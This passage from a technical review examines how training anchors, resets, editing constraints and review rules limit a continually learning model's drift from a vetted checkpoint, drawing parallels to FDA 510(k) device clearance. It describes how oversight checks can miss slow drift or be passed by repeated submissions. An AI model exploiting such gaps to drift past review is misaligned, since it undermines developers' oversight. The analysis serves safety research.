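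Unlike Zhang and Ba, they measured the divergence from the original model, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Fixed and moving anchors gave answers of similar quality at small divergences, but at larger ones quality fell sooner with a fixed anchor. The moving anchors reached the best scores, but at a higher divergence from the original. These results fit the prediction that a moving anchor lets the model move further from the original, and show that distance alone doesn't determine quality. Lowering β with a fixed anchor didn't match the moving anchors' results, and Ackermann and colleagues later found the same for GRPO with anchor resets.

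The quality scores included harmlessness, which GPT-4 rated on 150 provocative prompts, and TR-DPO also scored higher than DPO on this measure. But the training data contained human preferences for harmless answers, so the additional movement was partly in a safe direction. The result doesn't show what happens when the training data favor harmful answers.

IPO's loss on a pair is smallest when M equals 1/(2β), which is 50 nats at the β of 0.01 that Gorbatovski and colleagues used in their Pythia experiments. With a fixed anchor, this value limits drift, because further training on the pair cannot lower the loss once M reaches it. A hard reset of the anchor returns M to zero, so training on the same pair can raise the log-odds by another 50 nats.

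Plain DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as M grows. If the same answer wins every comparison in the data, even a fixed anchor only slows the drift. In an idealised calculation, M grows with the logarithm of the number of steps when the anchor is fixed, but the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of steps when the anchor closely follows the model.

Some later descriptions treat a fixed anchor as a fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents TR-DPO as a remedy for a "stale reference model", because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference grows until it prevents further improvement. This view is reasonable when the model's distance from its starting point reflects learning, but not when a developer relies on tests of the original model.

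### Blends that keep the original model

An anchor can move at every step and still limit drift if it always contains part of the original model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method of this kind, Nash-MD, for learning from comparisons between answers. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats on average once the preferences include a penalty for leaving the original. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the method to conversations, and writes the anchor as a geometric mixture of the current policy π_t and the original policy μ:

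$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-w}\,\mu(y)^{w}$$

Each update maximises the estimated value of the answers minus the KL divergence from this mixture. The solution multiplies the mixture by an exponential of the value. If x is the log-probability of an answer relative to the original, ignoring the constant that makes probabilities sum to one, then

$$x_{t+1}=(1-w)\,x_t+\text{push}$$

This is the same equation as for a fixed anchor with a pull of w. With w = 0.01 and a push of 0.05, x settles at 5 and the mixture at 4.95. The mixture trails the model by only 0.05, compared with 2.5 for the EMA anchor with η = 0.99, yet only the mixture stops the drift. Whether an anchor stops drift depends on whether the original keeps a constant weight in it, and the anchor's closeness to the current model is a poor guide to that.

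The extension to conversations includes a proof that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised problem. In the proof, the original model's weight falls from 100% at the start to 0.1% after about 2,000 steps. The limit on drift remains because each push shrinks in the same proportion.

For language models, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a simpler version that measures the KL penalty directly from the original policy. The mixture becomes the opponent whose answers the model is trained to beat. Another variant uses an EMA of the model's weights as the opponent, so an average can be used in training without being the anchor.

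An anchor that blends the original model with the current one gives less protection when training takes only a small gradient step each time. If the anchor's pull has strength k and the original has weight w in the blend, the effective pull towards the original is wk, and the offset settles at b/(wk). With k = 0.01 and half the weight on the original, the offset settles at 10. With 1% on the original, it settles at 500, and the model would be more than 300 from the original after 10,000 updates. The limit is the same if the blend uses an EMA instead of the current model, because the EMA catches up once the model stops moving.

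### Returning the weights towards the start

Other designs pull back the weights themselves. WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) trains policies with an EMA anchor, averages them, and then interpolates the result back towards the starting weights. The anchor alone would not limit drift over many rounds, but the interpolation can if it is always towards the original model.

Suppose each round moves the model by 20 in the same direction, and interpolation then halves its distance from an anchor. If the anchor is the original model, the model ends each round at most 20 away from it, however many rounds follow. If the anchor is the model as it was at the start of that round, as in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, each round adds 10, and 25 rounds add 250.

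Zhang and Ba tested WARP on their search tasks, where it averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. They attribute the low score to the way it applies the KL penalty. WARP penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, and these penalties add up over long answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether averaging or interpolation works.

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the model at regular intervals with an EMA of its recent weights, rather than using the EMA as an anchor. It then restarts the EMA from the original model. Each new average therefore includes some of the original, which limits drift even without a KL penalty.

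The limit is tighter when resets are more frequent. In the one-dimensional process with η = 0.99 and no other pull, resetting every 100 updates keeps the mean offset between 5 and 10. With 400 updates between resets, the original has almost no weight in the moving average by the time the average replaces the model. After 10,000 updates, the offset just after a reset is about 306, and it would level off only at about 840.

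## What happens to models that are updated hundreds or thousands of times in sequence?

If the previous sections are right, a model whose anchor follows it can look stable for a long time and still move far from its vetted checkpoint. Few language model runs have lasted long enough to test this. Researchers have studied much longer sequences of updates in image classifiers that adapt to incoming data, language models that receive thousands of factual edits, and models trained on their predecessors' outputs.

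### Image classifiers that keep adapting

Test-time adaptation means training a model on the inputs it receives after release, without correct labels. A classifier trained on clean photographs might have to classify images with fog or sensor noise. Tent, a common method, adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more confident in its predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the update reinforces the error, which can affect later predictions. Researchers say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model.

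*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called CoTTA to prevent this. A student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher, whose weights are an EMA of the student's. After each update, CoTTA restores a random 1% of the student's weights to their original values. On average, these resets pull as strongly as a fixed anchor with k = 0.01, so in the one-dimensional process the offset again settles at about 5. The standard deviation is larger, about 11 instead of 7, because some weights go much longer than others without a reset. Unlike a KL penalty, the resets pull equally strongly in every direction, including those that don't affect behaviour.

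On small images with 15 kinds of corruption, the teacher reduced the error rate from 20.7% to 18.3%. Averaging its predictions over altered copies of each image brought the rate down to 17.4%, and restoring weights to 16.2%. In a longer test, a model that labels street scenes went through fog, night, rain and snow ten times, with one update for each of 16,000 images. Between the first round and the last, Tent's score in fog fell from 69.0 to 61.8, while CoTTA's went from 70.9 to 70.8.

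Even this test was too short to reveal CoTTA's weakness. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called CCC, with streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually turns into another. At 64 images per update, each stream takes about 117,000 updates. The paper also proposed RDumb, a deliberately simple method that resets the whole model to its original weights every 1,000 updates. The table shows average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

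| Method | Return to the original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not needed | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | weights never change | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | none | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | random restoration | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | none | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | penalty on distance from the initial weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
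| RDumb | full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA and EATA differ only in the penalty, so comparing them directly tests the effect of a fixed anchor. On the medium streams, the anchor raised the score from 1.1% for ETA to 35.4% for EATA. On a shorter benchmark, where ETA hadn't yet collapsed, the anchor lowered the score by 2 points.

RDumb uses ETA's objective with no penalty. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On a new corruption, ETA's accuracy peaks after about 200 updates, then falls more slowly than it rose. In a separate test, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 updates (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125.

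CoTTA collapsed at all three levels despite its restoration step. Press and colleagues describe the restoration rate as 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the original paper, which would allow about ten times as much drift. A penalty can also be too weak. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Strengthening EATA's penalty didn't help.

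Feedback is one possible explanation. As shown earlier, a push that grows as the model moves further from its anchor can overpower even a fixed anchor. A reset limits how long errors can grow, so it works however fast they grow.

### Pulls that grow with distance

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) introduces PeTTA, a method that pulls the model back toward the original more strongly the further it moves away. PeTTA compares the network's internal features with those of the original and, as they diverge, increases a penalty on the weights and slows the EMA teacher's updates. It also penalises the KL divergence of the original model's predictions from the current model's.

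The researchers took a classifier through the same 15 corruptions 20 times. With RoTTA, an earlier method that also has an EMA teacher, the error rate rose from 24.6% on the first visit to 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model. With PeTTA, it fell from 24.3% to 23.0%. Another method, TRIBE, had a lower error rate than PeTTA over 20 visits, and its risk of collapse became clear only when the test continued to 40 visits.

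Most of PeTTA's improvement came from its penalty on predictions. Without any penalty, the average error was 42.6%. A penalty of constant strength on the weights reduced it only to 42.0%, while the penalty on predictions alone reduced it to 25.4% and the full method to 22.8%. The pattern was the same on a larger benchmark. These results support measuring a model's distance from its anchor by its behaviour rather than its weights, at least when that behaviour is measured on the inputs the model receives.

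PeTTA's advantage over resets is doubtful. Hoang and colleagues report an average error of 64% on CCC for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. But they describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, not every 1,000 updates, which would leave it almost no time to adapt. In two later papers, PeTTA was much less accurate than RDumb on CCC. In one of them, its accuracy was 13.4%, compared with 37.0% for RDumb and 16.8% for the unadapted model.

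### A frozen teacher or one that follows

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) also contains one of the clearest comparisons between fixed and moving references. The researchers trained students with two objectives and changed only whether the teacher stayed frozen or followed the student through a moving average with a coefficient of 0.999. The teacher acts as an anchor because training pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's. The table shows the student's accuracy.

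| Objective and stream | No adaptation | EMA teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, one pass | 18.0% | 27.3% | 28.8% |
| Consistency, 20 passes | 18.0% | 7.9% | 31.3% |
| Consistency, CCC | 16.8% | 1.6% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, one pass | 18.0% | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| Contrastive, 20 passes | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.9% |
| Contrastive, CCC | 16.8% | 5.8% | 31.8% |

After one pass, the frozen and moving teachers were nearly equal, so a short evaluation would give no reason to prefer either. A slower EMA only postponed the moving teacher's decline. With CoTTA and an EMA coefficient of 0.9999, the moving teacher beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell far below it over 100.

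The earlier calculations for an EMA anchor assumed pushes of constant size, but here the pushes can grow. Once the teacher picks up some of the student's errors, its predictions become worse targets, which makes the student's next errors larger. A frozen teacher also makes mistakes, but the student doesn't make them more frequent.

Sójka and colleagues then applied frozen teachers to four existing methods on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one point below that of the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases with an EMA teacher and in 3 with a frozen one. But freezing the teacher reduced CoTTA's accuracy on one long benchmark from 52.8% to 35.4%. With the EMA teacher, however, the share of images that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong was still rising at the end, which suggests that the EMA teacher's lead might not have lasted.

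Recent work on resets tries to keep more of what the model has learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) resets a model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and then only in the layers nearest the output. This raised one method's accuracy on the hardest CCC streams from 15.4% with regular resets to 22.2%, with gains of 2 to 3 points on the easier streams. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead triggers resets by changes in entropy or KL divergence, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points above RDumb's on the medium streams.

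These methods move the model back towards its original weights when they detect a warning sign, whereas a similar trigger in the language-switching experiment moved the anchor forward. Lim and colleagues also found that unnecessary resets did little harm. When they lowered the threshold, which made false alarms more common, accuracy improved.

### Thousands of edits to a language model

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a language model, such as who holds an office, without retraining the whole network. Many methods treat a weight matrix W as a table that turns a key vector k, which represents the subject of a fact, into a value vector that represents what the model knows about it. An edit finds a new value, v_new, that produces the desired answer, then changes W so that the key leads to it. In the simplest version, which *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses, the n-th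 edit gives

$$W_n=W_{n-1}+\frac{(v_{\text{new}}-W_{n-1}k)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The old value, v_old = W_{n−1}k, comes from the latest weights, so each edit starts where the last one ended. Multiplying out the squares gives the effect on the matrix's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|W_n\|^2=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

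The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. If the new value is longer by the same proportion each time, the norm grows exponentially, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* reports exponential growth in its experiments. A 0.05% increase in the squared norm would be hard to notice after one edit, but 10,000 such increases would make the norm 12 times as large.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights increased the norms of the edited matrices more than tenfold with a method called MEMIT and doubled them with AlphaEdit. The norms rose with every edit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same steady growth with four methods on a smaller model, GPT2-XL, along with declining performance on eight other tasks.

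The norm of the weights is still a poor substitute for their distance from the original weights. A matrix can change completely while keeping the same norm. The norm can also grow too late to serve as a warning. In the image classifiers that Press and colleagues studied, the weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed.

Later edits also do more damage than early ones. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracked the condition number of the edited matrix, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any vector. This number sets an upper limit on how much one edit can disturb other facts, and it rose rapidly with every method tested. By the 201st edit, the limit was already much higher than for the first. A rule that caps every edit at the same change in weights would therefore allow more and more disturbance.

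*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the total change in a model's internal representations as the sum of the changes from individual edits. Adding up these changes is simple as long as the main directions of variation stay fixed, but in practice those directions drift rapidly. The same problem arises with the Fisher matrix F.

### Constraints on the accumulated edits

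AlphaEdit allows only changes to a weight matrix that keep its output the same for a sample of keys representing the model's original knowledge. The sample never changes, so it acts as a fixed reference. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), such methods still slightly alter the protected knowledge, and these alterations accumulate over many edits. *BetaEdit* corrects for them and also protects all earlier edits, recalculating the permitted directions of change periodically, for example every 1,000 edits.

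Another method, REVIVE, protects the directions in which the original matrix has its strongest effects. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tests it over 20,000 edits and reports much less growth in the norm and more stable internal representations.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares how much the norm can grow under different editing methods and tests the methods over 10,000 single edits. The norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, but at most with the logarithm of that number if the method includes a penalty that accounts for them. It stays within a fixed limit if the sequence is equivalent to making all the edits in one batch. These are worst cases for the norm and don't directly measure the model's other abilities, but they show that a developer can update a model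 one step at a time and still limit the total change, provided the calculation keeps enough information about earlier edits.

### Which model does STABLE's budget refer to?

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) uses a gate to check every update, which takes the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be merged into the main ones. The gate accepts the adapter if it stays within a budget. If it doesn't, the gate scales the adapter down, using the largest scale between 10% and 100% that fits the budget, and rejects the adapter if no scale fits. The budget can limit the KL divergence, the loss of correct answers on earlier questions, or the loss of confidence.

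The description of the KL budget compares the adapted model with the "base" model, which could mean the original or the latest merged version. The results suggest it means the latest merged version. The table shows averages over 12 runs of eight updates each to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Divergences are in bits per token, and the accuracy change is the average over the eight steps.

| Gate and budget | KL between consecutive models | KL from original to final model | Change in accuracy |
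|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.5 bits | 0.27–0.38 | 1.46 | −2.5 points |
| KL, 0.7 bits | 0.25–0.45 | 1.56 | +1.9 points |
| Correct answers, 7% loss | 0.19–0.52 | 1.39 | +5.0 points |

If the 0.5-bit budget had applied to divergence from the original, the final model should not have reached 1.46 bits. The rejections also suggest that the budget was not measured from the original. With a 0.7-bit budget measured that way, the gate should reject more updates as drift accumulates, but rejections fell from three of 12 at the second update to none at the seventh and eighth.

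STABLE most likely has a step limit, not a fixed anchor. Tightening the budget from 0.7 to 0.5 bits reduced the total divergence by only about 7%, and the gate based on correct answers left the model closer to the original than either KL gate did. This inference isn't certain, because the gate and the final measurement may have used different questions, and Hoy and Celik removed some outliers.

The total of 1.56 bits is less than the 2.5-bit sum of the seven reported steps, so the updates seem to have partly cancelled each other out. Eight updates are too few to show whether that would continue. The tables also include no run without a gate, so they can't show how much drift the gates prevented.

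### Models trained on earlier models' outputs

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of a model is trained on the outputs of the one before it. In their simplest case, each generation is a normal distribution whose mean and variance are estimated from a sample of the previous one.

When each generation is fitted to samples from the previous one, the mean follows a random walk and the variance tends to shrink. The variance estimate is correct on average, but the typical estimate is slightly too low, and these shortfalls multiply, so variety is lost even though the sampling noise is unbiased. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically shrinks by about 1% each time. It falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. In experiments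 on a small language model, later generations also deteriorated, but the damage was minor when each training set included 10% of the original data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares models whose training data are replaced at each generation to models whose training data accumulate. In a linear regression where every generation adds the same amount of independent noise, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's if the data are replaced, but never more than π²/6 (about 1.64) times if they accumulate. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

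A simple average shows why. Let xₙ be the estimate after n generations. If each new data set has a bias b and noise eₙ relative to the latest estimate, then

$$\text{replace: } x_n=x_{n-1}+b+e_n,\qquad \text{accumulate: } x_n=x_{n-1}+\frac{b+e_n}{n}$$

When data accumulate, the nth set is only 1/n of the total, so the steps shrink. The variances of the noise add up to a finite sum, but the total bias keeps growing with the logarithm of n, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on does. The theorem assumes no such bias. The table gives calculated values, measured from the model fitted to the original data, after 10,000 generations with the bias of 0.05 and noise of 1 used earlier.

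| Data in each generation | Average offset | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest outputs | 500 | 100 |
| All data so far | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 10% original, 90% newest outputs | 0.45 | 2.1 |

Accumulating all data works about as well here as keeping a constant 10% of the original. A constant share gives the original data the same influence in every generation, so the offset stops growing at 0.45. With accumulation, the original's share falls towards zero and the offset keeps growing, though very slowly. Accumulation also makes it harder to teach the model anything new, because the data added in the ten-thousandth update get only one ten-thousandth of the weight.

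Retained data act as a fixed anchor because their contribution to the loss always has its minimum at the same behaviour. Training on examples from a distribution p₀ minimises

$$-\sum_y p_0(y)\log\pi(y)=H(p_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy H(p₀) doesn't depend on the model, so the remaining term is a KL penalty measured from p₀. If a developer keeps answers that the vetted checkpoint wrote, p₀ is that checkpoint. This penalty compares the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so it guards better against the model losing old answers than against it picking up rare new behaviour.

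Later disputes are partly about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a small share of generated data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with a bounded error, which need not fall to zero. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examined a practical limit on accumulation, which is that training on an ever larger data set takes ever more compute. When each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of all the data so far, the error was higher than with full accumulation but levelled off.

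### An anchor on the latest weights that stiffens

The same arithmetic appears in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). When training on a new task, it adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

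Here θ* is the solution for the previous task, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i. The penalty strongly resists changes to weights that mattered for the old task and lets the others move freely. For several tasks, the paper proposed a separate penalty for each, centred on the weights at the end of that task.

Huszár (2018), in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, objected that using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts early tasks more than once. The solution after tasks A and B already takes A into account, so a penalty centred there protects both. Suppose there is one weight and every task has the same curvature. With separate penalties, the solution after a third task C is (1.5A + 0.5B + C)/3, where each letter stands for the value that is best for that task. A counts three times as much as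 B. Huszár proposed a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, whose stiffness is the sum of the Fisher information from all earlier tasks, which gives (A + B + C)/3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that their version worked well in practice.

So an anchor centred on the latest weights doesn't have to forget. If mₙ is the value that task n prefers, the single penalty with accumulated stiffness gives

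$$\theta_n=\theta_{n-1}+\frac{m_n-\theta_{n-1}}{n}$$

which is the average of all the tasks and has the same form as the equation for accumulating data. If the stiffness stays constant instead, each new task moves the weight halfway to its preferred value. After ten tasks, the first one has a weight of 0.2% instead of 10%.

The result is exact only for quadratic losses. In a real network, the Fisher information changes as the weights move, so the penalty gradually becomes a worse summary of earlier tasks. Lim and colleagues combine resets with a relative of EWC that penalises movement away from an average of past weights, using a running estimate of each weight's importance. Removing the importance estimates lowered average accuracy on CCC only from 38.3% to 37.8%, so they contributed much less than the resets.

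A method that preserves what a model learned in the past can still let it move far from the vetted checkpoint. Suppose a parameter is set to an equally weighted average over tasks, with the checkpoint counted as one task. If 99 later updates all pull the parameter toward the same new value, it moves 99% of the way there. The original EWC gives extra weight to early tasks, which might be an advantage for a developer who wants to limit drift.

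### How far the comparison with language agents goes

A deployed agent that learns from its own work resembles these systems. Its training data depend on what earlier versions did, so errors can feed back into later updates, as they did in the self-training agents described earlier. Its developer will also have to predict its long-run behavior from a short test. CoTTA was stable for ten rounds of weather conditions and TRIBE led for 20 visits, but both collapsed on some longer streams.

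The comparison between classifiers and agents is weakest when the agent gets outside feedback. A classifier under test-time adaptation has no correct labels, so nothing corrects it when it becomes confidently wrong. An agent may have user ratings or answers checked by a program. Reliable checks can stop this kind of error from growing, but consistently flawed ratings can push the agent's updates steadily in one direction, a pressure the classifiers don't face.

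The classifiers also lose much less from a reset. Tent, ETA and RDumb adjust only a small set of normalisation weights, and ETA needed about 200 updates to adapt to a new corruption. An agent might lose months of learning, unless the developer had kept the data and could retrain the agent on it, as with the restarts in iterated RLHF.

These experiments measure failures that are easy to see, such as falling accuracy, incoherent text or predictions limited to a few classes. An agent's values could drift while its answers stayed varied and its scores kept rising, and an alarm based on accuracy or variety would then never trigger a reset.

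## When should an anchor be advanced, and what should the new one be checked against?

A developer can move the anchor to a newer version of the model only after that version has passed a full review. Never moving the anchor eventually holds back useful learning, and letting the training program move it automatically doesn't limit drift. With reviews, the model stays close to a version that people have tested until the anchor next moves, but how far it can drift over many reviews depends on what the reviewers check.

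### What a reviewed anchor secures

Suppose the developer keeps the live model within a total variation of D from its anchor. By the triangle inequality, after K approvals the anchor is at most KD from the vetted checkpoint, and the live model is at most (K + 1)D from it. These limits depend on the number of approvals, not the number of updates. If D is 0.05 and the developer makes 1,000 updates between reviews, the anchor is at most 0.25 from the vetted checkpoint after five approvals and 5,000 updates. A limit of 0.05 on each update, measured from the latest version, would guarantee nothing after 20 updates, because the changes could then add up to 1, the maximum total variation.

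The limit still grows, but more slowly. KD reaches 1, the largest possible total variation, after 20 approvals, which takes less than two years at one approval a month. KL divergence can grow faster, with the square of the number of approvals.

Most of the protection therefore has to come from the tests in each review. If reviewers repeat every test that the vetted checkpoint passed and add tests for whatever the model has since learned to do, passing them is evidence that the new version is safe, and its distance from the first version matters less. If reviewers only check that the new version resembles the last approved one, small changes can still add up as they do with any moving anchor, only more slowly.

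Sampling error further weakens comparisons between neighbouring versions. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises by 0.2 percentage points with each approval, from 1% to 5% over 20 approvals, and reviewers test each version on 2,000 prompts. Neighbouring versions never differ by more than about 0.6 standard errors, so each increase would look like noise. The twentieth approved version differs from the original by more than 7 standard errors.

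The live model may keep learning during a full review, so reviewers have to test a frozen copy, and the developer should move the anchor to that copy rather than to the live model at the time of approval. In the one-dimensional process with a bias of 0.05 and no pull, moving the anchor to the live model after a review that lasted 1,000 updates would add an average of 50 units of untested drift. The old anchor also has to stay in use until the review ends.

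### Three rules for approving a new anchor

One rule is to limit the total distance from the vetted checkpoint, however many steps are approved. This caps the accumulated change but also restricts learning. With a limit of 1 nat and approved steps of 0.01 nats, a developer can advance the anchor about 100 times if the steps go in independent directions, but only 10 times if they all go in the same direction. Useful learning often continues in one direction, as in the RLVR experiments, so it can reach the limit quickly.

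When the model reaches the limit, the developer can stop teaching it, retrain from the vetted checkpoint or raise the limit. Raising the limit every time the model reaches it would make the limit another moving anchor. Total change is also a crude measure of danger, because losing refusals may change the model much less than a harmless shift in style.

Another rule is to test each version against absolute pass marks, such as at most 5% harmful answers on a set of difficult requests. The hundredth version has to meet the same standard as the first, so tolerances don't add up. But if the vetted checkpoint gave harmful answers 1% of the time, a later version could give five times as many and still pass. The tests also place no limit on behaviour they don't measure, whereas a distance measured on a wide range of prompts would at least register a change nobody had thought to test for.

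Repeated attempts weaken pass marks further. A model with a true rate of 6% has about a 20% chance of passing a 5% mark on 500 prompts. If a developer submits five such versions and tests each on fresh prompts, there is about a 67% chance that at least one passes. If the developer reuses the same prompts instead, it may gradually choose training methods that suit those prompts.

The remaining rule compares each candidate with both the vetted checkpoint and the last approved version. Comparing it with the last approved version helps to find the update that caused a sudden fault, and comparing it with the vetted checkpoint reveals slow changes. However, the vetted checkpoint becomes less useful when the model takes on new work. For example, if the checkpoint could never operate a payment system, reviewers can learn little from its behaviour about how a later version should operate one.

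This rule can also let the model lose safety improvements. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and training lowers the rate to 1%. If a candidate may be one percentage point worse than the last approved version but no worse than the original, four approvals can take the rate back to 5%. A developer can prevent this by tightening the pass mark after each lasting improvement.

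For a single measured rate, a limit relative to the original model is equivalent to an absolute pass mark. If the original's rate is 1% and the rule allows a rise of three percentage points, the pass mark is 4%. The choice between the two kinds of limit therefore matters mainly for behaviour that has no test of its own. It makes sense to set absolute pass marks for the harms a developer can name, and to treat a large distance from the vetted checkpoint as a reason for broader testing rather than automatic rejection.

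### How the FDA counts small software changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with similar questions for medical devices. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The manufacturer may later fix bugs or add features, but it needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use.

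FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends that manufacturers compare a device with the version the agency most recently cleared. They should do this after every change, even if they have made several smaller changes since that clearance. When the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold, they should apply for a new clearance, though each change may have seemed negligible on its own.

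This is reviewed re-anchoring. The guidance's term "original device" can mislead, because for a device with several clearances it means the latest cleared version, not the first. The rule stops unreviewed changes from accumulating without limit between clearances, but it does not limit how far a device can move over a series of clearances.

Several details would carry over to a model that keeps learning:

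- The manufacturer should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why, since each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.
- Good test results don't remove the need for a review. If the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs a new clearance even when routine tests find nothing unexpected.
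- A new application should also describe earlier changes that didn't need a clearance of their own, if they concern something that the first application would have covered.
- A change that only restores the most recently cleared specification is unlikely to need a new clearance. For a model, the equivalent would be going back to the last approved checkpoint.

The threshold is a matter of judgment, and the manufacturer makes the first judgment about its own product. It has to document the change and let FDA investigators see the records. The underlying regulation is legally binding, but the guidance is not.

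In its webinar *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA told manufacturers to decide whether a changed device needs a review by comparing it only with their own device as last cleared, not with other predicate devices. Once they apply, however, the FDA again reviews the device for substantial equivalence to a predicate, which may itself have been cleared in the same way.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

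*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for the ASR XL, an implant that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 52 versions of the hip socket and 15 femoral heads and sleeves.

The clearance focused on three features of the implant: a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal-on-metal joint, and femoral heads 57 to 63 millimetres across, which were larger than those of the total hip prostheses used as predicates. No other device combined all three features, but the FDA assessed the implant by comparing it with earlier devices.

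Checking a new device's features separately against several predecessors can allow a larger change than checking the whole device against one. Suppose three earlier devices each have a different unusual feature. A new device with all three features differs from each predecessor in two ways, even though every feature has a precedent. The combination may behave in a way that no earlier device did.

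The same could happen if reviewers compared a language model's coding behaviour with one approved version, its use of memory with another and its tone with a third. Each part could look familiar while the combination was new. To avoid this, reviewers need to test the whole candidate, including on tasks that use several of its new abilities at once.

The checks at each link in the chain were also weak. As *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* points out, the 510(k) process isn't intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. Many of the predicates had never had such an evaluation, and some were no longer in use because of poor clinical results. A chain of the same length would be much safer if every link had passed demanding tests of its own.

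The case shows that a long series of acceptable comparisons can end in an unsafe product. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a device that had already caused problems. We also can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the length of the series and how much from weak evidence for each comparison.

### Plans for devices that keep learning

A manufacturer that often retrains an AI model would need frequent clearances under the ordinary rule. In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no further clearance.

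The FDA reissued its advice on such plans for AI in August 2025, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the previous edition, the FDA recommended that a plan contain three parts: a list of the specific modifications; a description of how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each one; and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

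The recommended tests compare each newly modified device with both the original, unmodified device and the last modified version. The risk assessment should also cover each modification by itself and the cumulative effect of all of them. The manufacturer sets absolute acceptance criteria in advance. If a modification fails them for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the modification.

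Congress also restricted which version of a device can serve as a predicate, or reference, for other devices. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, it must be the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under the plan. A version produced by automatic retraining therefore can't start a new chain merely because the retraining followed an approved plan.

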